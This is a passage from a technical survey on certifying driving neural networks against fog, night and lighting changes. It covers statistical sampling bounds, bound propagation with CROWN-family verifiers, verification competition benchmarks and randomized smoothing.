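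Ninety percent of the simulated runs fell within 0.9 m, but the margin of 0.1 lowers the guaranteed share to 80%. To guarantee 90%, a tester could cut the margin to 0.05, which takes 1,521 runs, and use the distance within which 95% of them fall.

The toolbox's other rule, scenario optimisation, takes the largest sampled value as the bound, as in the percentile argument. It gave 1.25 m instead of 0.9 m. Its sample count is

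$$n \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{e}{e-1}\left(\ln\frac{1}{g} + m\right),$$

where ε is the accepted failure probability and m is the number of quantities that the tester fits to the samples. With ε = 0.1, g = 0.001 and m = 1, that comes to 126 runs. The rule is safe but wasteful when m = 1, since the clean-sample formula needs only 66 for the same claim.

The more general formula is useful when the network outputs a planned path instead of one steering number. Anderson and Sojoudi fit a region around the sampled outputs to learn where the outputs lie as well as whether they are safe. An ellipse fits a long, thin cloud of points better than a circle does, but it has more parameters and so needs more samples. For a point in the plane, a circle has three parameters (two for the centre and one for the radius), and at ε = 1% and 95% confidence the formula requires 949 samples. An engineer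 who only needs a limit can reduce each path to one number, such as its greatest sideways distance from the clear-weather path, and the 299-sample rule still applies.

### From a grid to a worst-case bound

A regular grid of strengths leaves gaps, as random samples do. To close them, the tester needs a limit on how fast the output change can vary with strength. A Lipschitz constant is a number L for which

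$$|\Delta(s) - \Delta(s')| \;\le\; L\,|s - s'| \quad \text{for all strengths } s, s'.$$

Suppose a tester divides the range of fog strengths from 0 to 1 into 100 equal cells and tests the centre of each. The spacing h is 0.01, so every strength is within h/2 = 0.005 of a tested one. If the output change has a Lipschitz constant of L = 0.2 with respect to fog strength, it can exceed its value at the nearest tested strength by at most 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001. If the largest change on the grid is 0.014, no fog strength changes the output by more than 0.015. This worst-case bound has no confidence level because the tester did not choose the strengths at random.

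The bound depends on L. Network A's steering change rises from 0.005 to 0.06 and falls back within a band 0.008 wide, so its L is at least 0.055/0.004, or 13.75. With L at 13.75, the correction at a spacing of 0.01 is 0.069, more than three times the tolerance, so the grid cannot certify the network. The spacing has to be about 0.002 to bring the correction under 0.015, the difference between 0.005 and the tolerance. A grid that fine has several points inside the band and would reveal the failure.

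The grid itself cannot give a reliable estimate of L. On the original grid, network A's outputs at neighbouring points are almost identical, so the steepest observed slope is close to zero, and the estimate misses the band just as the grid did. A reliable L has to come from the network's weights, which requires part of a worst-case calculation.

The number of images in a grid also grows quickly with the number of weather settings. With 100 values each for fog density, sun height, cloud and road wetness, one scene needs 100⁴ = 10⁸ images. A coarser grid is enough if the constant is 0.2 for each setting and the largest change on the grid is 0.005, because the remaining margin of 0.015 allows a spacing of 0.0375. That grid has 27 values per setting, or 531,441 images. Random sampling needs 299 images for any number of settings, but it supports a weaker claim.

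Ghalan and colleagues argue against testing on the grounds that ten fog strengths at each of the 133 camera positions on their arterial road make 10¹³³ combinations, more than anyone could drive. That count is right for whole drives in which the fog varies independently from one position to the next. For claims about single images, each position is a separate question, so testing ten strengths at each takes only 1,330 network runs. Their objection still applies to single images in one respect, because testing ten strengths leaves the strengths between them untested.

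### Stopping early

Hoeffding's inequality requires the tester to fix n in advance, but the number needed depends on how the network behaves. If a network fails on 30% of foggy images, nobody needs 18,445 samples to see that it misses a 5% limit. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, use a margin that stays valid whenever the tester decides to stop:

$$\varepsilon(n) = \sqrt{\frac{0.6\,\ln(\log_{1.1} n + 1) + b}{n}}.$$

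The constant b rises with the required confidence and is roughly 3 at 95%. The logarithmic term keeps the bound valid even if we check the result after every sample. It grows slowly, from 2.3 at 100 samples to 3.0 at a million.

At 18,445 samples, this margin is about 0.018 instead of the fixed-size test's 0.01, and reducing it to 0.01 takes around 60,000 samples, more than three times as many. The test saves samples when the network's failure rate is far from the limit. For the network that fails 30% of the time, the interval lies entirely above 5% after about 90 samples, so the tester can stop. If the failure rate is close to the limit, the test runs for a long time. The 299-sample rule is better for someone who already knows which claim to test and expects no failures.

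Zhang and colleagues built their method for image classifiers whose inputs undergo random rotation, colour shifts, blur and similar changes. A sample counts as stable when no class probability moves by more than half the gap between the two most likely classes. If those probabilities are 0.7 and 0.2, any change below 0.25 leaves the label unchanged. A larger change can also leave the label unchanged, so the method may understate a classifier's robustness. For a driving network, the natural test is whether the output change stays within τ. The rest of the procedure stays the same, and each guarantee applies to a single image.

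### Very rare failures

To support a failure probability of one in a million, a tester needs about three million samples without a failure. Estimating a probability that small, as opposed to limiting it, takes more still. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted multi-level splitting, a method from the early 1950s, to neural networks. It breaks one rare event into a chain of common ones. With levels ℓ₁ < ℓ₂ < … < ℓ_K = τ, and with ℓ₀ low enough that every sample reaches it,

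$$P(|\Delta| \ge \tau) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P\big(|\Delta| \ge \ell_k \;\big|\; |\Delta| \ge \ell_{k-1}\big).$$

If each of six conditional probabilities is 0.1, the product is 10⁻⁶.

In the steering example, the tester might draw 1,000 weather conditions and set the first level at the 100th-largest output change, say 0.006. The tester then copies the top 100 conditions at random until there are 1,000 again, and moves each copy by a series of small random steps, cancelling any step that takes its output change below 0.006. These steps are a form of Metropolis–Hastings sampling, and they spread the copies over the region above the level. The top 100 of the new set determine the next level, perhaps 0.009, and the cycle repeats until the level reaches the tolerance of 0.02.

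With ten steps per copy, six levels take about 51,000 network runs. If the moved copies behaved like independent samples, the estimate would have a typical error of about 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million runs for the same accuracy.

The samples are not fully independent, because many copies descend from the same ancestor. Webb and colleagues point out that more steps reduce the correlation, but some remains. Neither the binomial limit nor Hoeffding's inequality applies to the product, so the output is an estimate without a finite-sample confidence level. Repeating the procedure several times shows how much the estimate varies, but it cannot reveal a region that every run misses.

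The method can miss such a region when the output change doesn't grow as conditions approach it. Suppose a network's output change is about 0.005 everywhere except in a band one-millionth of the range wide, where it jumps to 0.06. The copies with the largest changes are then no closer to the band than the others, and the levels rise slowly through small, harmless differences. Splitting suits networks whose steering changes steadily as conditions worsen, especially when there are several weather settings. With only one strength to vary and a reliable Lipschitz constant, a grid is simpler and gives a more certain result.

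If a network never fails, the levels would never reach the tolerance and the procedure would run forever, so Webb and colleagues stop it once the running estimate falls below a chosen floor, P_min, and report zero. They acknowledge that any failure the procedure finds is a definite counterexample, which an engineer can inspect, but finding none is only statistical evidence that none exists.

### Statistical guarantees in driving

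In *Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks in Vision-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Bernardeschi, Lami and colleagues (2025) applied statistical analysis to end-to-end driving networks. Their framework evaluates perception and decision-making networks under changes to the camera image, identifies weaknesses, and provides probabilistic guarantees on the networks' behaviour. They concentrated on changes too small for a person to notice. Ghalan and colleagues observe that large physical changes, such as a drop in light over the whole scene, remain an open problem.

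The same calculation would work for fog or dusk, since it requires only independent samples and a definition of failure. But the results do not carry over to those conditions, because a sampled bound covers only the distribution the tester drew from.

That dependence also affects methods that calculate the failure probability without sampling. For example, PROVEN bounds the network between linear functions to calculate how likely random input noise is to change the answer. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) calls the bounds from such methods loose and warns that the assumed noise distribution does not always fit real applications. The same concern applies on a larger scale to weather simulators.

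Sampling can also be combined with formal verification. In *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied whether small changes could make an object vanish from the output of YOLO, a family of networks that detect objects in images. They estimated the range of the network's outputs under random perturbations, then formally verified, for every output in that range, the code that removes overlapping detections. An engineer could split a driving system in the same way, by sampling the network's steering and then proving what a steering-rate limiter does with any value in the sampled range. The combined result would still be probabilistic because the steering range is estimated from samples.

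### Mistakes that invalidate the confidence level

Every formula above assumes independent samples, but consecutive video frames are not independent. In the simulations of Ghalan and colleagues, the car travels at 20 mph and the network steers five times a second, so the car moves only 1.8 m between frames. If a tester records 50 separate fog banks for four seconds each at that rate, and none of the 1,000 frames exceeds the tolerance, the clean-sample formula gives a failure probability of at most 0.3%. But the fog and the road hardly change in four seconds. If the frames from one bank always pass or fail together, the tester has only 50 independent samples, and the formula gives a bound of 5.8%. Testers can avoid this error by drawing camera positions and strengths independently, or by counting each drive as a single sample.

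Extending a test after a disappointing result also breaks the guarantee. Suppose a tester plans 299 samples, sees one failure, and continues to 473, the correct number for a test that allows one failure from the start. A network with a failure probability of exactly 1% has a 5.0% chance of passing at 299 and a further 2.6% chance of failing there but passing at 473, so the chance of a false pass is 7.6%. Allowing a third check at 628 raises it to 9.3%. Starting over with new samples is worse. A network with a failure probability of 1.1% passes a single 299-sample test only 3.7% of the time, but it passes 53% of the time if the tester runs the test up to twenty times and reports the first clean run. A tester who wants to keep sampling can use the margin from Zhang and colleagues, or plan the checks in advance and divide the 5% among them.

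Tuning on the test samples removes the guarantee. If the engineers retrain the network on the strengths that failed and run the same 299 images again, a clean result shows little more than that training worked on those images. Similarly, if the only two failures occur at fog strengths above 0.9, the tester cannot cut the range to 0.9 and report the remaining samples as a clean test, because the same samples determined the cut. The new range needs new samples. Choosing between networks is a milder problem. If a team tests 20 candidates and keeps one that passes, a bad network may have passed by luck. Allowing each candidate a twentieth of the 5% error probability raises the requirement from 299 to 597 samples, and the claim then holds for whichever network the team keeps.

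The last mistake is to treat a limit for a random image as a limit for every image. Suppose 100 road images are each tested at ten random fog strengths, and the network fails only on one image, a sharp bend, where it fails at all ten. The pooled count is 10 failures in 1,000, which gives an exact limit of about 1.7%. That limit is roughly right for a random image from that road in random fog, although the shared images make the samples less independent than the formula assumes. It does not hold for every image, since the car fails at that bend in any fog. A per-image claim needs a separate test at each position, with the 5% divided among the tests. For the 133 positions on the arterial road, a limit of 1% everywhere takes 785 samples per position, or 104,405 in all.

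## Computing worst-case bounds from the network's weights

Bound propagation uses the network's weights from the start. It passes a range of weather or lighting strengths through the network's layers algebraically and returns limits on the output that hold for every strength in the range. Testing a grid of strengths can also give a worst-case bound, but only with information from the weights.

### From a range of strengths to a range of steering

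The calculation starts with an input range, such as a fog strength s between 0 and 1. If the fog is a linear blend between two renders, every pixel value is a linear function of s, and so is every weighted sum z in the network's first layer. Each sum therefore reaches its lowest value l and highest value u at the two ends of the range, where they are easy to compute.

Each sum then goes through a ReLU. If l is at least zero, the ReLU passes z on unchanged. If u is at most zero, it outputs zero. In both cases the result is still linear in s, and the calculation loses nothing. If z can be negative or positive, the ReLU is undecided and its output has a kink at zero. The method encloses the kinked curve between two straight lines:

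$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at l and u. The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope α between 0 and 1.

The next layer forms weighted sums of these outputs. To get an upper limit on a sum, the method uses the upper line wherever the weight is positive and the lower line wherever it is negative. For a lower limit it does the reverse. Repeating this through all the layers gives two linear functions of s, one above the steering output and one below it. The highest value of the first and the lowest value of the second are the limits on the steering. CROWN, a widely used algorithm from 2018, does the substitution backwards, from the output to the input, so that terms in the same variable can cancel before it takes any maximum.

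### A network with two ReLUs

Take a toy network whose steering is

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(2s-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s-0.5), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

Below s = 0.5, both ReLUs output zero. Above it, y = (2s − 1) − (s − 0.5) = s − 0.5. The true steering range is therefore 0 to 0.5.

Bound propagation has to find this without trying every s. The first sum, 2s − 1, runs from −1 to 1, and the second, s − 0.5, runs from −0.5 to 0.5, so both ReLUs are undecided. With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line for the first ReLU is (2s − 1 + 1)/2, which equals s. With l = −0.5 and u = 0.5, the upper line for the second is s/2. Taking α = 0 makes both lower lines zero. Then

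$$y \;\le\; s - 0 \;\le\; 1, \qquad y \;\ge\; 0 - \tfrac{s}{2} \;\ge\; -0.5.$$

The bound is [−0.5, 1], three times as wide as the true range. If the tolerance were 0.6, an engineer could not certify this network with this bound, although its steering never moves by more than 0.5. The upper limit of 1 would require the first ReLU to output 1 while the second outputs 0, which never happens because both depend on the same s and turn on together.

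We can now split the range at s = 0.5. On the left half, both sums are at most zero, so both ReLUs are off and the output is 0. On the right half, both ReLUs are on and the output is s − 0.5, which runs from 0 to 0.5. Combining the halves gives [0, 0.5], which is the true range.

The split works only because the method keeps each ReLU's output as a function of s. A cruder version stores only each unit's minimum and maximum. On the right half, it would store [0, 1] for the first ReLU and [0, 0.5] for the second, and subtracting them would give [−0.5, 1] again.

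Splitting tightens the bound even when no split point is at the ReLU's kink. With three equal pieces, the kink is inside the middle piece, and the flat lower lines give a combined bound of [−0.17, 0.5]. With fifteen pieces, the bound is [−0.03, 0.5]. The error shrinks because the gap between the upper line and the ReLU is widest at the kink, where it is −lu/(u − l), and halving both l and u halves that gap.

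Better slopes also tighten the bound. In the unsplit example, using α = 1 for the second ReLU gives y ≤ s − (s − 0.5) = 0.5, and using α = 0.25 for the first gives y ≥ (2s − 1)/4 − s/2 = −0.25. The bound becomes [−0.25, 0.5] without any splitting. α-CROWN, a refinement of CROWN, searches for good slopes automatically. Another refinement, β-CROWN, splits undecided ReLUs into "on" and "off" cases instead of splitting the input range. 100 undecided ReLUs can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of cases, so when the input is a single strength, splitting the input range usually takes less compute.

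### Why the bound can be too wide but never too narrow

Each step replaces a set of possible values with one that contains it. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), in *PRIMA*, call an approximation sound if, for every input in the starting set, the true output lies in the approximate output set. Chaining sound steps gives a sound result, so no strength of weather or lighting change in the range can push the steering outside the final limits. But the extra values that each step lets in accumulate from layer to layer, and Müller and colleagues note that the error can grow exponentially with depth.

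A bound above the tolerance therefore means that either the network steers too far at some strength or the calculation is too loose. Splitting further can show which, as can running the network at a few hundred strengths and looking for a real failure. The true worst case lies between the largest output change found that way and the computed bound.

Some looseness comes from the set of images rather than from the network. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that when one pass of such a method verifies a set of images, it also verifies every weighted average of those images. This adds no looseness for a straight-line blend, because averages of images on the line are also on the line. A gamma change traces a curve, so one pass over a long stretch of it must also cover averages that no gamma value produces. Splitting the curve into short pieces helps here too, because each piece is nearly straight.

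The bounds are guaranteed never to be too narrow only if the arithmetic is exact and the software is correct. Computers round numbers, and the car may run a compressed version of the network whose outputs differ slightly from those of the version the engineer verified. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the annual contest for verifiers handles rounding. The organisers check each claimed failure by running the network in a fixed software environment, and they treat an output that misses the failure threshold by up to 0.0001 as a borderline case. That is half a percent of a steering tolerance of 0.02, and an engineer can reserve that amount as a margin.

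Software errors are harder to allow for. The contest deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. Two of its benchmarks are designed to catch faulty verifiers. One contains failures that ordinary searches are unlikely to find, and the other encodes logic puzzles whose answers the organisers already know. An engineer can run a similar check on a driving network by sampling strengths of the weather or lighting change and confirming that every output lies inside the computed limits. If any output falls outside them by more than rounding can explain, the software is wrong.

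### Putting the weather in front of the network

Most verifiers take a network and a box of allowed inputs, which sets a lowest and a highest value for each input number. A box of pixel values again allows static and repainted lanes. Semantify-NN, the method of Mohapatra and colleagues, keeps the verifier and adds layers in front of the network that compute the altered image from the strengths of the weather and lighting changes. The enlarged network therefore takes those strengths as its inputs.

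Brightness and contrast show how this works. Let c be the contrast change and b the brightness change. For a pixel value x, the altered value before clipping is v = (1 + c)x + b, and clipping it to the range from 0 to 1 takes two ReLUs:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(v) - \mathrm{ReLU}(v-1).$$

The image is fixed, so each pixel value x is a known number, and v is a weighted sum of the inputs c and b with weights x and 1. The photograph's pixel values therefore become weights in the new first layer. For a PilotNet image, the enlarged network has 2 inputs instead of 39,600. Each photograph needs its own first layer, but building one takes almost no work.

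The clipping adds two ReLUs per pixel value, or 79,200 in total, nearly as many as the driving network has. They loosen the bound only where the declared range can push a pixel past black or white. A straight-line blend between two renders needs no clipping, since every point on the line is a weighted average of two valid images. Its front layer is linear, with the clear image as the constants and the difference between the two renders as the weights.

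Mohapatra and colleagues' results for lightness, the property closest to nightfall, show the gain from this change most clearly. They tested a small traffic-sign classifier on randomly chosen test images, with lightness measured from 0 (black) to 1 (white). When they converted the lightness shift into a separate limit for each pixel, they could certify an average shift of only 0.005. Putting the transformation in front of the network raised this to 0.134, and splitting the range into pieces raised it to 0.332. A grid search found misclassifications at an average shift of 0.365, so the split bound was within about 10% of the best possible. These results come from one small classifier, which has to keep the same label, whereas a steering network has to keep its output within a tolerance.

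Splitting works well here because there are only a few strengths to split. Along a straight-line blend, each sum in the driving network's first layer is linear in s, so it changes sign at most once. If the range is cut into 16 pieces, each first-layer ReLU switches between on and off in at most one of them. Units in deeper layers can switch more often, but most of them stay on or off throughout a short piece, so the bound over that piece is close to exact.

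The method works poorly for transformations that move things in the image. Mohapatra and colleagues needed about 40,000 pieces to get useful bounds for rotating small pictures, since a rotated pixel takes its value from one neighbour after another. They reduced the computation by finding the range of each ReLU's input separately for every piece, merging those ranges, and then building the linear limits once. Haze and dimming change the colour of pixels in place, so they are much easier to bound. A raindrop falling across the image behaves more like a rotation.

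### The cost of each added weather setting

A single strength cut into 16 pieces needs 16 calculations per image. If the engineer also wants to vary the height of the sun, each fog piece has to go with each sun piece, and the number becomes 256. The growth continues at this rate:

| Weather settings | Pieces per image | Pieces for 133 camera positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2,128 |
| 2 | 256 | 34,048 |
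| 3 | 4,096 | 544,768 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 8,716,288 |

Splitting also helps less with two settings. With one setting, a first-layer ReLU switches at a single point, so it is undecided in one of the 16 pieces. With two settings, it switches along a line that crosses up to 31 of the 256 pieces. The share of pieces in which that ReLU is undecided can therefore rise from 6% to 12%, and the engineer may need smaller pieces to reach the same accuracy.

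In practice a verifier can split the range unevenly. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the leading verifier, describes the usual procedure, which is to compute a bound over the whole box, stop if it is good enough, and otherwise split the box and repeat on the parts. Large regions of mild weather may pass without being split, so most of the splitting happens where the steering comes near the tolerance. According to the tutorial, a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. That makes three or even four settings plausible for a small network, but a larger network needs more memory for each piece.

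Combining settings also requires a model of how they combine. Fog at night differs from the sum of the fog difference and the night difference, because fog scatters light from the headlights. Adding the two differences is convenient for the verifier, but the resulting set contains images that no camera would record. Multiplying a darkness factor by a fog factor may be more accurate, but the product of two unknowns is not linear, so the verifier has to enclose it between linear limits as well.

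### Bounds on steering networks before 2025

Müller and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to compute bounds for a full-size version of the PilotNet architecture. Their network had 107,032 units and more than 27 million connections. They trained it on 31,834 frames from a public driving dataset from the online school Udacity, using adversarial training, which shows the network altered images so that it learns to resist them. They then computed bounds on every twentieth frame in a test set of 1,974.

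PRIMA was evaluated on a driving network with pixel noise of up to 1/255 or 2/255 of the brightness range, not weather. Without noise, the network's steering was off by 7.37° on average. With noise of 1/255, PRIMA guaranteed an average error of at most 10.17°, against 10.35° for GPUPoly, an earlier bound propagation method that treats each ReLU separately. PRIMA took about 130 seconds per image and GPUPoly 1.55 seconds, so tightening the bound by 0.18° took over 80 times as long.

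PRIMA's advantage was larger at 2/255, where the range of steering angles it could not exclude was 16.54° wide on average, compared with 19.63° for GPUPoly. PRIMA gets narrower bounds by enclosing the outputs of three ReLUs at a time, which rules out some combinations that cannot occur, such as the 1 and 0 in the toy example. Even so, a range of more than 16° is very wide for noise of less than 1% of the brightness scale. Splitting the input range is infeasible with tens of thousands of independent inputs, and these results fairly represent what a verifier can do without it.

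Two years later, Yuan and colleagues used weather. They randomly selected 500 dashboard-camera images of 256 by 128 pixels, and placed their GCERT generator, which adds rain or fog to a clear photograph, in front of a steering network. A weight between 0 and 1 controls the strength of the filter. A certificate means that the network provably keeps its steering decision for all filter strengths up to the stated one. These are the shares of images they certified:

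| Filter | Up to 0.2 | Up to 0.5 | Up to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 97.5% | 80.3% | 70.9% |
| Fog | 96.2% | 75.2% | 61.7% |

The 61.7% is a lower bound, because AI², the verifier they used, scales to images of this size but cannot settle every case. They acknowledge that a failed certification may reflect a real change in steering or only a loose bound, so the other 38.3% of images in heavy fog are undecided. Since only the fog strength varies, sampling a few hundred strengths on each of those images would have taken little compute and shown how many were real failures.

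The percentages are hard to use as evidence about driving. The account of the experiment gives no tolerance in degrees, so it is unclear how much the steering could move and still count as unchanged. Also, 97.5% of 500 images is 487.5, so at least some of the rates must be averages or come from a slightly different number of images.

When only one strength varies, the exact range of outputs can in principle be computed. Yuan and colleagues point out that a ReLU network turns a straight segment of inputs into a chain of straight segments. A program can follow the chain and compute the output at both ends and at every bend. In the toy network the only bend is at s = 0.5, so the outputs at 0, 0.5 and 1 (which are 0, 0 and 0.5) give the exact range, 0 to 0.5. Yuan and colleagues used this method on classifiers of handwritten digits, where the largest network took under four seconds per image.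 They used AI² for the driving images partly because the number of bends grows quickly with the size of the network.

### Recent work on driving networks

Ghalan and colleagues used basic CROWN on networks of 5,152 to 101,888 ReLUs. They modelled fog, night and low sun as straight-line blends between renders, and cut the range of strengths into 16 pieces at every camera position. With only four pieces, one bound was 1.07 times the tolerance. Searching for better slopes with α-CROWN took far longer and improved the bounds very little. This agrees with the toy example, where better slopes halved the error at the lower end but a split removed that error.

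Among networks with the same number of ReLUs, deeper ones had bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times wider than shallower ones, as expected if each layer adds its own looseness. Reducing the number of ReLUs did not always tighten the bounds. On the arterial road, the bounds for fog became wider as the networks got smaller. Ghalan and colleagues had first trained a larger network on each road and then trained the smaller ones to imitate it. They computed bounds only for the smaller networks, so the certificates do not cover the larger ones.

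Bounding the output at all 133 positions on the arterial road took 2,128 calculations and a few minutes on one graphics processor, or very roughly a tenth of a second per calculation. PRIMA had needed over two minutes per image for a network of similar size. Hardware and verification software account for some of the difference, but PRIMA's bounds also covered 39,600 independent pixel values, whereas each CROWN calculation covered a single strength over a sixteenth of its range. The smaller input set probably accounts for most of the speedup, because CROWN dates from 2018. Checking whether the car keeps to its lane takes a separate calculation, which uses these per-image bounds and also depends on the car's speed and size.

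Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, started from a region of driving images instead of a single scene. They trained one network to compress simulator images into short codes and another to rebuild the images from those codes. They grouped the codes by driving action, connected the second network's output to the steering network's input, and used α,β-CROWN (a verifier that combines both refinements of CROWN) to check whole regions of codes. A typical requirement is that every image in the "left turn" region leads to a left-turn command.

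That requirement compares the steering with the correct direction, so a network that always drives straight would fail it. It is also coarse, since a left turn that is much too gentle would pass. To improve robustness, they retrained the image model on pictures with changed brightness, motion blur, rotation and shifts. Brightness and blur are semantic transformations, but a large enough sideways shift of the road changes the correct steering. Results that combine all four changes therefore do not isolate the effect of light.

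### How large a network can be

In 2021, Müller and colleagues reported that β-CROWN supported only classification, not steering outputs, and doubted that it would scale to the full PilotNet architecture. That limitation is now out of date. The 2026 version of α,β-CROWN accepts convolutional, pooling, recurrent and transformer layers, and smooth functions such as tanh as well as ReLUs. It also won the 2026 VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verification tools. Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools for that year, while Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported 8 teams for 2025 in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

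The benchmarks indicate what the field attempts, but a problem's inclusion does not mean that any tool solves it. One benchmark uses VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, over 500 times as many as the original PilotNet. Its tasks range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, and a verifier that handles one altered pixel may be unable to handle fog in the same network. Others use residual networks with 17 to 19 convolutional layers on images 32 or 64 pixels a side, with a limit of 100 seconds per image.

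The transformer benchmark is much smaller. Its two networks have two or three layers and three attention heads each, and they classify about 60% of small photographs correctly. The α,β-CROWN team shrank them and replaced one kind of internal normalisation to make verification possible. The object-detection benchmark is a version of YOLO with a much smaller main network and images of 52 by 52 pixels. An end-to-end driving system with a large transformer and several cameras is far larger than these networks.

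Width and training matter as much as the parameter count. Ladner and colleagues describe tests on networks of about seven layers, trained specifically to make certification easier. In these tests, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 tasks and failed to finish 2,994 of them, about 5%. On the hardest network, a wide one that classified small colour photographs, it ran out of time on 14% of tasks. That network classified 85% of the photographs correctly, but α,β-CROWN could certify its answer on only 60%.

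All these tasks involve independent pixel changes, so they provide little evidence about sets with one or two strengths. A benchmark based on an aircraft that taxis by camera is a closer match. An image generator feeds the controller, and the combined network has four inputs, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for changes in its surroundings. For weather on a driving network, Ghalan and colleagues' 101,888 ReLUs are probably a better guide to what is practical today than VGG-16's 138 million parameters, though nothing suggests that they are the upper limit.

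### What the developer has to supply

A verifier needs the network's trained weights and exact architecture, whereas sampling needs neither. An outside assessor can therefore compute the bounds only if the developer shares both.

The verifier must support every operation between the strength of the weather or lighting effect and the steering output. Cropping and shrinking qualify, but JPEG compression or a camera's automatic exposure may not, and if the engineer leaves such a step out, the bound does not cover its effect. Common file formats make networks and requirements easier to exchange. Contest entries use ONNX for networks and VNN-LIB for requirements. A new version of VNN-LIB in 2026 can express nonlinear conditions and requirements that involve several networks.

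The developer must also describe the weather as a set that the verifier can represent, and choose a tolerance τ. The clear-weather steering f(x) is computed in advance, so the condition |Δ(s)| ≤ τ becomes two limits on the output, which must be at least f(x) − τ and at most f(x) + τ. If the network outputs a planned path, each coordinate of each point has its own pair of limits.

*Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) describes α,β-CROWN as a function that takes the network, the box, the allowed set of outputs and a time limit, and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". A developer should record "unknown" as a separate result, because counting it as a failure would reject some sound networks, and counting it as a pass would drop the guarantee for the images that were hardest to verify.

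## Certifying a network by averaging over random transformations

Randomized smoothing also gives a guarantee for every strength up to some limit, but it doesn't use the network's weights. The car runs the driving network on many randomly altered copies of each camera image and steers by the median output. The guarantee applies to this whole procedure, called the smoothed network, and not to the original network, called the base network.

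### How far the strength can move

The argument is easiest to follow for a classifier and a change in brightness. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) defines a smoothed classifier that transforms the image at random strengths and returns the class with the highest average score from the base classifier. For brightness, it draws each strength ε from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ and adds ε to every pixel.

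Suppose the scene gets brighter by δ before the camera records it. Adding δ and then ε is the same as adding δ + ε, so the base network receives the original scene under random shifts with mean δ instead of 0. If δ is small compared with σ, the two distributions overlap heavily, so an answer that is common under one cannot be rare under the other.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistical testing, makes this exact. Take any set of shifts that has probability p under the first distribution. Its probability p′ under the second satisfies

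$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \tfrac{|\delta|}{\sigma}\right) \;\le\; p' \;\le\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \tfrac{|\delta|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The set that gains most from a brighter scene contains every shift above some cut-off, because the largest shifts become more likely by the largest factor. Moving the mean by δ then has the same effect as moving the cut-off by δ/σ standard deviations.

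If the base network outputs the winning class with probability p_A over the random draws, that class keeps more than half of the probability under any brightness shift δ with |δ| < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.4, a class that wins more than 84.1% of the draws remains the prediction for every brightness shift of magnitude up to 0.4.

This argument doesn't depend on what happens inside the base network, so an assessor needs only its outputs, as with plain sampling. The car must then drive with the smoothed network. Network A, the invented network with one narrow bad band of fog strengths, shows why. If 0.8% of the sampled outputs are wrong, their median hardly moves, so the smoothed network can pass while the base network still makes its 0.06 error inside the band.

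### Transformations that compose and transformations that interpolate

The proof relies on two successive brightness shifts having the same effect as a single shift. Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice, at any two strengths, is the same as applying it once at some third strength, and additive if that third strength is the sum of the first two. Brightness is additive, and so is Gaussian blur if its strength is measured as the square of the blur radius.

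Contrast and brightness together are resolvable but not additive. Li and colleagues write the change as e^k(x + b). Applying (k₁, b₁) and then (k₂, b₂) gives

$$e^{k_1+k_2}\left(x + b_1 + e^{-k_1} b_2\right).$$

If the scene's contrast has already risen by a factor of 1.4, a random brightness shift applied afterwards has the same effect as a shift 1/1.4, or 71%, as large applied before the contrast change. The certificate therefore includes an extra step that lowers p_A to account for the changed noise.

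Rotation is not resolvable. Rotating an image by 15° twice gives a slightly different result from rotating it by 30° once, since each rotation computes new pixels by interpolating between old ones. Li and colleagues handle this in three steps:

1. Rotate the image to N evenly spaced angles across the range.
2. At each angle, smooth the classifier with independent random noise on every pixel. This gives a radius, a distance in pixel values within which the label cannot change.
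3. Compute a limit on the interpolation error, the largest distance between any rotated image in the range and the nearest of the N. If it is below the smallest radius, the label holds at every angle.

The third step uses a finer grid of angles and a Lipschitz constant, like the grid argument for steering, but this constant is computed from the picture's pixels, not the network's weights. On small photographs, the calculation took under two seconds on average with 556 angles and 200 finer steps between each neighbouring pair. The larger drawback is that the classifier has to recognise noisy images.

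### Certified accuracy on photographs

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and certifies over the whole declared range. Li and colleagues measured it on 500 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a 0.1% chance of error in each certificate.

Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2023) replaced the separate derivation for each transformation with a numerical one in *General Lipschitz*. Their method calculates a limit on how fast the probability of the correct class can fall as the transformation strengths change, and adds up these limits along a path from no change to the final strengths. One check at the end of the path then certifies every point on it. This makes new combinations, such as gamma with contrast, easier to certify, but only when each transformation is resolvable. Their experiments also used 500 ImageNet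 images, with 1,000 random samples for each.

| Source | Change and range | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Brightness ±0.4 | 70.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Brightness ±0.4, contrast ±40% | 61.4% |
| Li and colleagues | Rotation ±30° | 30.4% |
| Korzh and colleagues | Brightness ±0.4 | 69% |
| Korzh and colleagues | Brightness ±0.4, contrast ±40% | 62% |
| Korzh and colleagues | Brightness ±0.2, contrast ±20%, translation up to 15 pixels | 6% |

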